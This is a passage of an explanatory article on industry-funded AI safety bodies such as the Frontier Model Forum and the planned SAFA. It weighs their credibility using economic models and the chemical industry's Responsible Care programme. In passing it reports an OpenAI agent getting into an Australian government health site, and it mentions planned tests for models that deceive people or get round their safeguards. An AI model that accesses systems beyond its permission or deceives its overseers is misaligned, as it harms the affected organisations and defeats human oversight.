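# Industry-backed AI safety councils and alliances: what makes them credible, and whether they change what companies do

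## What AI safety councils and alliances are, and how they are formed

AI safety councils and alliances are bodies through which companies that build or sell artificial intelligence jointly promise to make it safer. Some publish guidance, some let competitors warn one another about dangers, and some are little more than a signed statement. The Partnership on AI, the oldest of the well-known ones, dates from 2016. Most of the rest appeared after ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience in late 2022. In the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an unusually ambitious one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). "Frontier" models are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Several of the newer bodies deal mainly with frontier models, because developers and officials fear that such models could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or make a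 biological weapon.

Disagreement about these bodies starts with the fact that companies pay for much of this work and often hold board seats. Supporters argue that a safety body without the leading companies would lack the knowledge and money to do anything useful. Critics see these bodies as publicity or an attempt to pre-empt legislation. A third group thinks industry backing settles little, and judges a body by who appoints its board, who may inspect a company, and what happens to a member that breaks its commitments.

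### Five forms

Founders use the words council, alliance, forum, coalition and partnership almost interchangeably, so a body's form is a better guide to its powers than its name.

An industry forum is a body whose members are competing companies that share information and agree on practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the best-known example, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), the founders wanted to promote safety research, standards and independent evaluation, work out best practices, and bring in other companies. The Forum's website now describes it as an industry-supported non-profit whose three tasks are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, advance science and independent research, and help information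 circulate. None of these tasks involves inspecting or punishing members.

In an association of companies and civil society, such as the Partnership on AI, charities, academics and campaign groups are members alongside the firms. The Partnership's non-commercial members can argue with the companies from the inside and resign publicly if they dislike what they find, but they cannot order a company to do anything.

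An advisory council is a smaller group of named outside experts whom a company or an alliance appoints to advise it, usually without power to bind it. Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019 and disbanded it in early April, after employees objected to one of the appointments.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and can check or punish them. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that FINRA oversees stockbroking firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google's policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) lists several similar organisations, including the North American Electric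 Reliability Corporation, and describes them as private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members" while a government agency keeps the final veto. The AI industry had no such organisation when Google wrote the paper. SAFA's planners modelled it on FINRA.

The lightest form is a jointly signed pledge, which need not create an organisation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, only twelve companies had published such a protocol, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Further pledges followed in autumn 2026, including a White House accord in September and a "Paris call" in November, which ten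 AI companies and a handful of governments backed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was still unclear how the Paris commitments would be enforced.

In practice, a company can belong to a forum, sign a pledge and appoint its own council in the same year. One body's work can also inform another's. Google suggested in its policy paper that a future regulator might base safety rules partly on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum. This overlap makes it easy to credit one body with another's powers. For example, a forum may write good guidance, but a company that ignores it breaks no rule.

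Four of the larger standing bodies compare as follows.

| Body | Launch | Founders | Money and governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft | Non-profit; contributions from companies and grants from foundations; a board that mixes company representatives with people from outside industry |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Non-profit; money from member companies, whose representatives sit on its board |
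| AI Alliance | December 2023 | IBM and Meta, with more than fifty other companies, universities and research organisations | Working groups that members run; founders planned a governing board and a technical oversight committee |
| Coalition for Secure AI | July 2024 | Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, PayPal and other technology companies | Money from sponsoring companies; a governing board and a technical steering committee, inside the standards organisation OASIS Open |

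Two more alliances followed in 2026, the Trusted Tech Alliance in February and the Open Secure AI Alliance in July.

The bodies in the table differ in purpose as well as membership. The AI Alliance promotes open development, in which anyone may download and alter a model, while the Coalition for Secure AI works to protect AI systems from attack. Only the Frontier Model Forum limits itself to the most capable models. The bodies receive money from companies, and their governance differs most clearly in whether anyone from outside the industry has a vote on the board.

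### How a body comes into being: the case of SAFA

These bodies tend to form in a similar order. An event makes inaction look risky, a convener brings rivals together, and a few companies agree to found a body. They then settle a charter and a budget, recruit well-respected leaders, and announce a launch. SAFA had completed roughly half of these steps by the autumn of 2026. Its formation is unusually well documented because the founders first tried to set it up with the government and failed.

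The trigger was Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic previewed in the spring of 2026. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, quotes a senior official who said the model was a "red flashing light" inside the administration. In May, President Trump nonetheless dropped a planned order that would have put AI models through an extended government review, after his adviser David Sacks talked him out of it. Trump later signed a slimmer version.

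In June, the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to restrict its GPT-5.6 model at launch to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Axios that the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call". The companies therefore had reason to want a standing procedure for testing models, both because the models were becoming dangerous and because the government had become hard to predict. A body that addressed the danger would also ease the uncertainty about government action, so the founders' motives are hard to judge from the plan alone.

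On 25 June, Google published a white paper proposing a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Industry would fund it, a federal department would oversee it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google proposed to identify frontier models at first by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, a figure taken from existing rules. A test of what a model can do, such as give expert-level help with a weapon, would soon replace that threshold.

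The first audits in Google's plan would be "procedural", meaning that an outside firm would check once a year whether a company had followed its own safety framework. The company could respond to the findings and propose corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common standards would come later, once the FARO had them, so the early audits could show whether a company had broken its own rules but not whether those rules were too weak.

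Hassabis had meanwhile spent months privately briefing the administration, European officials and the heads of rival laboratories. On 14 July he published his version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that passed certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceived people or tried to get round its safeguards. Once the review had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger grew serious enough.

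The body's independence would depend partly on who funds it, who designs its tests and who sits on its board. In his essay, Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because testing on this scale needs a lot of computing power and staff whom the laboratories would otherwise hire. He also accepted that the body would at first consult the laboratories on the tests their own models had to pass. To address this, he proposed that it build up its own "held-out" tests, whose questions developers do not see, so that nobody could train a model to do well on them. The board in the essay "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, while Axios, after interviewing him, described a board with an independent majority. Without that majority, industry representatives could outvote the independent members.

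Other laboratory heads wanted something firmer. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from the first day. Anthropic later took part in SAFA, which was weaker than what Amodei had asked for.

For some weeks the government looked likely to take over the idea. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, modelled on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By 21 July support for such a body was building (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the makers of state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI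 Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August progress on the draft had reportedly stopped (Hess 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

Accounts of the reason differ somewhat. The Wall Street Journal's sources pointed to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who told Trump in separate conversations that they worried about who would be chosen for the body and about power concentrating in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote only that the order had not won enough support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible because the administration was split, with Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, often pressing for more scrutiny.

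The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the American technology publication The Information. The companies had asked for federal oversight and did not get it. If this account is right, SAFA exists partly because the government preferred to wait, so it is not simply a scheme to keep government out.

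Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That confirmation is the firmest evidence for the plan. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for its 24 September report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which gave the body's tentative name and a target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027.

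By 李's account, a working group had given SAFA four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before developers deploy them
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- setting up a system to accredit independent auditors

The group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members thought it might not have the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests to its programme, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Membership was also undecided. SAFA would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. The planners did not expect Meta and many developers of open models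 to be in the first round, but they could be included later if their models crossed the threshold.

Setting the September plan beside the two earlier proposals shows how much the loss of government backing changed.

| | Google's FARO, June 2026 | Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | SAFA, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Supervision by a federal department | Federal oversight; joint testing with federal agencies | None in the plan |
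| Checks before release | The company attests that it followed its own framework | Review up to 30 days ahead, voluntary at first | Support for outside testing; SAFA's own part undecided |
| Auditors | Annual audits, reported in confidence | Outside auditors help with assessments | Accreditation of auditors |
| Means of compulsion | Compulsory audits possible later | No access to the US market without a pass | Not yet set out |

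The bottom row matters most because Hassabis's body would eventually have controlled access to a market, a power only a government can grant. A private association can expel a member, publish the member's failings or fine it under a contract, but the companies had not said whether SAFA would do any of these. That left, in September, a body for writing standards and approving auditors. It was structured as a self-regulatory organisation but so far had only the powers of an industry forum.

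The working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and nobody had yet formally approached some of them. 李's account gives no budget or charter. Hassabis, whose idea the body had been, stopped running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind. He said he would give more time to policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

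No launch announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had surfaced by 5 December 2026, but the companies' own timetable still had some weeks to run, so this is weak evidence of either progress or failure. By then, the White House accord also covered part of SAFA's intended work. All three companies signed the accord on 29 September, promising outside audits and regular meetings to set safety standards (Business Standard, *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model*, 2026). At a meeting with officials in early December, the signatories accepted deadlines of 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January for minimum internal standards (The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Both dates fall within SAFA's launch window. The companies may use SAFA to carry out the accord, or the accord may have made SAFA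 less urgent to them.

### Perceived and warranted credibility

The perceived credibility of a body like SAFA is how far an audience believes it will do what it says, which surveys and experiments can measure. Its warranted credibility is how far its powers and record justify that belief. Assessing this requires reading the charter, finding out who can inspect what, and checking whether members kept their promises.

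How much people trust a council or alliance is not evidence of how well it works. A council of famous scientists that meets twice a year and cannot see any company's test results may win more trust than it deserves. A technical group that quietly gets rivals to warn one another about attacks may deserve more trust than it gets, since hardly anyone outside the industry has heard of it.

Perceived credibility also depends on the audience. Members of the public mostly see a headline and a list of names. Officials want to know whether a body will reduce the need for them to regulate or get in their way, and they may disagree with each other. While some of Trump's senior aides were pressing for more oversight, Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Investors may care less about safety itself than about whether membership lowers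 the risk of a lawsuit or another overnight freeze. Business customers may want a certificate to show their own auditors. Staff know from the inside what it takes to keep a promise, and some are harsh critics. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to outside worries about risk by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

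People were making judgements of this kind about SAFA before it had a charter, a member list or any published standards. These judgements all concern its perceived credibility. Its warranted credibility will depend on terms that its founders had not made public by December 2026, especially whether it can examine a model against the developer's wishes and what it can do when a member refuses.

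## The case that industry backing makes a safety body credible

The strongest advocates of industry backing are executives of the companies that would provide it. They argue that the companies have the knowledge and the models, that rivals can check one another, that an agreement among competitors is harder to fake than one company's promise, and that a voluntary body can start work before a legislature acts. Research on other industries adds a selfish motive. When one company's accident also harms its competitors, each company wants the others to be careful. Outsiders may find this motive easier to believe than goodwill.

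### Four arguments for involving the companies

Testing a frontier model takes computing power and what Hassabis called "world-class technical talent". The companies have most of both, so he looked to them for most of the money. He also wanted his standards body to update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and to retire those that had become too easy, which a part-time panel of outsiders could not keep doing.

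Policy researchers outside the AI labs accept that a safety body needs companies to take part. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the US standards agency, wrote that expertise was concentrating in the private sector. They expected people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way to be the scarcest resource. They also noted that companies now grant outsiders access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. This means that companies have to take part, but not that they should govern the body. A compulsory levy could fund computing power and salaries without giving the companies that pay it a vote.

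The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* similarly presents the technical and operational expertise of member firms as the means of keeping advanced systems safe, and adds that the Forum does not lobby. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told members of Congress in June that he had joined because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for getting information about AI risks out of the industry. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists more than $10 million in research funding, some of it for a test of models' abilities in virology, and a series of technical reports on managing severe risks. The technical reports are better evidence for the Forum's case than the funding is. Any rich foundation could have paid for the research, but few people outside the member companies have had to run a safety framework inside a frontier laboratory.

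Competitors also have the skill and motive to inspect one another well, because their engineers know where such models tend to fail and the companies gain when a rival's weakness comes to light. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some warnings under an agreement they signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, these warnings cover flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

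Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly agreed to go further by testing each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes a legally binding agreement under which each would have tested the other's commercial models through a programming interface, without keeping any of the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, and it was unclear whether the companies had finalized the deal, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*.

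Tests on those terms would find faults only after customers had the model. Two companies that test each other also have a reason to be lenient, since each will be tested by the other. In September, Amodei made a stronger offer, proposing to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Rivalry may have helped secure that promise, because a company that refused to match the offer would have looked as if it had something to hide.

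One argument for industry backing is that a joint standard is harder to produce just for show than a single company's promise. A company can write a promise in an afternoon and drop it just as easily. A joint standard requires months of negotiation with competitors, who will resist any wording that favours somebody else, and afterwards each signatory has a reason to expose another's breach. But long negotiations don't prove that the standard is demanding, since competitors can also agree on something lenient that suits them all.

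Economists would call membership of such a body a signal, which is informative only if a careless company would find it too expensive to imitate. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) sets out the conditions for this. Joining must cost poor performers more than they gain from it, while good performers must still want to join. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual companies.

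Public endorsement meets none of these conditions. Martin Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Block co-founder Jack Dorsey among those who praised Hassabis's proposal in July. They gave up nothing by praising it, whereas a company would give up a good deal by handing an unreleased model to testers who might delay its launch. The argument therefore supports the credibility of a body with strict entry rules and outside audits, but gives little support to that of a joint statement.

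Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made speed his main argument. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "building a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". He wrote that industry standards would "complement—not replace" compulsory federal safeguards, which he urged Congress to pass before it adjourned, and he endorsed four California bills in the same post. He considered industry standards for monitoring the most urgent, so that developers notice when a model breaks the limits people have set for it while pursuing its task.

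Hassabis also wanted to move quickly, telling Axios that he wanted his standards body running within months. Companies can also act across borders, which a national parliament cannot. "Firms can regulate where nations cannot," said Andrew King, Barnett's co-author, in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*.

Voluntary bodies have a mixed record on speed. Forum members took twenty months from the founding to sign their information-sharing agreement, and by 5 December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had launched. By then, California's law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents had already been in force for eleven months. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, notes that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, while the bills in Congress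 have yet to pass. So a voluntary body could well act before Congress does, and might have auditors at work before Illinois does.

### Shared reputation

These arguments explain what companies could contribute to a safety body, but not why they would keep contributing once safety work became expensive. The most developed answer is that companies in an industry share a reputation. Customers, investors and officials often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so after an accident they think worse of the whole industry.

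Barnett and King collected examples from several industries. After one drug company recalled a product, the shares of fifty rivals fell 1% on average. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the founding chairman of the industry's new safety institute said each plant operator was "a hostage of each other licensee".

AI companies had a similar experience in 2026. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, got into an Australian government health website. On 10 November the government released the recommendations of its review of the incident and announced plans for compulsory safety rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic and Google would have to comply too, although the agent was not theirs.

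Barnett and King measured the effect in the American chemical industry. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Five years later, the main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes and public outreach, and from 1990 every member had to take part.

The researchers searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They kept 92 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. Among 735 companies with chemical operations, they then compared the share price movements of those not at fault in the five days after each accident with what the overall market's movement would have predicted.

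Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, that loss rose to about 1.1%, and after the launch it was negligible. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period, so its rivals' losses between Bhopal and the launch were almost as large.

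After 1989, accidents at member companies did less damage to other companies. Non-members benefited as much as members, because membership gave a company no extra protection when another company had an accident. This counts against the idea that joining signals safety to investors, since they did not treat members as safer. Critics had pointed out that the programme had no outside certification.

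This is fairly strong evidence that shared reputation exists and can recover, but weaker evidence that Responsible Care caused the recovery, because it was a single programme with a single start date and much else changed around 1990. Barnett and King found no sign that the memory of Bhopal had simply faded with time. However, only about 4% of their observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% figure is based on few accidents.

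Share prices also reflect what investors expect an accident to cost companies, which is different from how dangerous the plants are. Barnett and King believe that the programme helped mainly through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and helped one another respond quickly after accidents. The researchers did not measure this outreach directly, but it would explain how the programme could help the industry even though earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than other companies.

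### Why each company is tempted to stop

Shared reputation gives companies a reason to make a safety agreement and also a reason to cheat on it. As a hypothetical example, suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of an accident in any year. An accident at one company costs that company 100 and each of the other four 40. A company can cut its own risk to 5% by spending 10 a year on safety. The table gives one company's expected yearly costs.

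| | Safety spending | Own accidents | Others' accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company spends | 0 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Only this company spends | 10 | 5 | 16 | 31 |
| All five spend | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| The other four spend, this one does not | 0 | 10 | 8 | 18 |

A company acting alone would spend 10 to save only 5, so it will not act. If all five companies spend 10, each saves 5 on its own accidents and 8 on the others', a total of 13, which makes the agreement worth having. But a company that then quietly stops saves 10 and adds only 5 to its expected losses from its own accidents. It gains 5, while its four competitors each lose 2. The agreement therefore holds only if stopping brings a further cost of more than 5.

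With these numbers, the agreement can survive one free rider, a company that benefits from the shared reputation without paying for it. The other four still save 11 each for the 10 they pay. If a second company stops paying, the remaining three save only 9 each and would do better to stop too. So it matters a good deal which companies stay outside, as Meta may do at first with SAFA.

Researchers who studied Responsible Care worried about the same weakness. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Michael Lenox discussed free riding and adverse selection, in which a scheme with weak entry rules attracts the companies with the most to hide. He and King had earlier concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

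Before a body can impose sanctions, it has to notice that a company has stopped spending on safety. It could take decades to detect this from accident counts, because in the example a company that has stopped still avoids accidents in 90% of years, compared with 95% for one that keeps its word. Inspectors would have to look at the safety work itself, including test results, staffing and the logs of what models did. They would need access to do that, which is why Amodei's offer to outside evaluators was worth more than another joint statement.

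Inspectors can deter lapses without catching every one. If they have a 50% chance each year of detecting a company that has stopped complying, the company must lose more than 10 when caught. If the chance is only 20%, it must lose more than 25.

Expulsion is the obvious penalty, but it deters a company only if membership is worth more than the company saves by skimping on safety. An expelled company would still benefit from the industry's good reputation, as non-members did in the chemical industry, so members would have to get something that outsiders cannot. That could be the Forum's private warnings about new attacks, or the prestige that Hassabis expects to come with the designation "Frontier Lab". The eventual penalty in his plan, losing the American market, would far outweigh any savings from skimping on safety, but a voluntary body cannot impose it.

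A voluntary body may hesitate to use even the penalties it has. Barnett and King observe that antitrust law often prevents American industry bodies from controlling and punishing their members, and that these bodies want to keep as many members as they can. Responsible Care relied largely on companies to report on themselves, and in its first years it punished hardly anyone. Expelling a leading AI laboratory would also end any inspections it had agreed to as a member.

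### Could companies simply hide their accidents?

All these calculations assume that accidents become public. An accident nobody hears about damages no company's reputation, and hiding one may cost much less than preventing it. If hidden accidents cost the companies nothing, at least 77% of accidents must become public for joint safety spending to pay for itself. Below that share, each company saves less than the 10 it spends.

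Barnett and King found their accidents in newspapers, so their results do not establish how common concealment is. An explosion that injures workers is hard to hide, but a model that misbehaves during a company's internal tests may have no outside witness. Even an outside victim does not guarantee openness; the Australian government, for example, described the disclosure of the OpenAI incident as inadequate.

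A defender of voluntary bodies can reply that hiding an accident is risky, because employees resign and talk, and the organisations that a model breaks into may notice. How far this deters a company depends on the odds of exposure and the size of the penalty. If one in four hidden accidents comes to light, exposure must cost a company more than four times as much as admitting the accident at once for honesty to be cheaper on average. A private association would struggle to impose a penalty that large, while a regulator or a court could do so more easily.

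The reply therefore depends on law. California already requires reports of critical incidents, and Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections. Lehane supports mandatory notice to any organisation whose security a model has breached, if the model then reached protected systems or confidential information. This fits his claim that industry standards complement legislation, but it also means the voluntary part might not work well alone.

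Making it less risky for companies to disclose problems would also help. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents and near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel offers something similar among competitors, since a member can warn the others of a flaw without causing a public scandal. But the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* treats such sharing as separate from incident reporting, in which a company informs the authorities within a set time. A member could therefore share everything with its competitors without telling the public.

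Companies may not need to hide accidents if they can persuade people to react less to them. King described something similar in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern.

Suppose the five companies in the example run a joint publicity campaign that costs each of them 2 and halves the damage an accident at one company does to each of the others, from 40 to 20. Each company's yearly costs fall from 26 to 20, which is less than the 23 it would pay if all five spent money on safety instead. If all five then added the safety work to the campaign, each would spend 10 to save only 9. Companies that decided on these figures alone would pay for the campaign and skip the safety work, and the risk of an accident would stay at 10%.

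## The case that such bodies mainly serve public relations

In the five-company example, publicity cost less than safety work and did more for the companies. Critics of industry-backed safety bodies think AI companies favor publicity for the same reasons. They argue that a council or alliance costs little and reassures people who might otherwise demand a law, while its members carry on much as before. Most of these critics agree that AI is dangerous, so they object to leaving the remedy to the companies that build it.

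### Who makes the charge

Aidan Gomez made his "cartel" charge in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026. He wrote that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Two weeks later Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told NBC that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough" (Hindustan Times, *Why does Bill Gates want AI laws?*, 2026). He wanted Congress to require monitoring of AI systems. Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, said the laboratories could not keep "marking your own homework" for another ten or twenty years. He wanted basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company, though not necessarily tests before release (Constantin, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, 2026).

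Gates, Clegg and OpenAI's Lehane think voluntary rules will not be enough. Gomez goes further and accuses the companies of bad faith. He also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with them for customers such as banks and defence ministries. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Gomez praised Trump for opposing self-regulation. But Trump had written a day earlier that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so he was not offering the public rules that Gomez says he wants.

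Campaign groups have less to gain commercially. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future accepted that the executives' warnings deserved attention but thought letting the executives design the safeguards would be a grave mistake, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'*.

Academics were making similar criticisms well before the current bodies existed. They used the term "ethics washing", modelled on "greenwashing", for talk of ethics that makes a company look responsible and so helps it avoid regulation. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) argued that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easier alternative to law and choosing whichever principles suited them. He proposed ways to tell serious commitments from token ones, including outside participation,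 independent oversight, and a clear explanation of how the commitments relate to existing law.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, in which, by his count, four of the 52 members were ethicists and industry was heavily represented. He helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), he wrote that other members pressed to have the phrase removed, and that the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. He still called the guidelines the best available anywhere. Because the Commission appointed the group, his account concerns industry members' influence on a text, not a body that companies founded.

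Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, accepted much of this criticism in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) but thought some critics had gone too far by dismissing moral argument itself because companies misused it. Her point also applies to safety bodies, which may do useful work even if a company founded them for the sake of its image.

"Public relations" covers at least four different mechanisms, and a body can suffer from one of them without the others.

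### Promises too vague to break

A promise is too vague to break if nobody can say in advance what would break it. Connor Martin negotiated binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the US government's committee on foreign investment. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he applied the same test to the White House accord of 29 September. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" have internal controls, a team to verify them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the results. Martin wrote that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove statements that use them false. The companies used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to set standards.

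Companies relying on vagueness would leave the main terms undefined, promise things they already did, and go years without anyone finding a breach. The accord fits the first two. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, pointed out that the signatories had not defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Every frontier laboratory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

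The deadlines that signatories accepted made the accord less vague, because outsiders can check whether each company has hired an auditor on time, although it is harder to check how much the company lets the auditor see. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were also voluntary, but they were specific enough for METR to count which companies had published a protocol and which had not. The companies that signed the accord had therefore shown two years earlier that they could write more exact voluntary promises.

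Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023, told David Sanger of the New York Times that officials knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. Officials followed the pledges with an executive order, which Trump later overrode (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). A vague pledge can therefore be a sincere first step, but whether the order survived depended on an election.

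### Members with the most to hide

The adverse selection that Lenox discussed can reinforce itself. Suppose a membership badge is worth 12 to a company as long as outsiders believe that members are careful. Joining and following the rules costs 10, while joining and ignoring them costs 1. If nobody inspects, a company that follows the rules gains 2 and one that ignores them gains 11. Outsiders then learn that half the members are careless, and the badge's value falls to 6. A company that follows the rules now loses 4, while one that ignores them still gains 5. The conscientious members leave or stop complying, and the badge keeps losing value.

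If adverse selection were at work, companies with poor records would join first, members would behave no better than outsiders with similar businesses, and careful companies would leave. These patterns are hard to observe in AI because almost all the leading American developers belong to at least one such body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed incidents involving their models by the time they signed the accord, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). But these companies also build many of the most capable models, and we know about the incidents because the companies disclosed them. All four would probably have both signed the accord and disclosed incidents even if adverse selection played no part.

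The mechanism is more likely to matter for a body with many members, such as the AI Alliance, than for SAFA, whose three founders are well known and closely watched. It could become a problem for SAFA if the founders admit new companies without inspecting them.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Gomez's word "cartel" combines two accusations. The first is that the companies are a cartel in the strict sense, competitors who agree to restrict what they sell or fix its price so that they all earn more. Amodei's call for a slowdown comes closest to this, because he asked the government to let rivals coordinate. The second is that large companies write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller ones cannot, which requires neither a secret agreement nor a slowdown.

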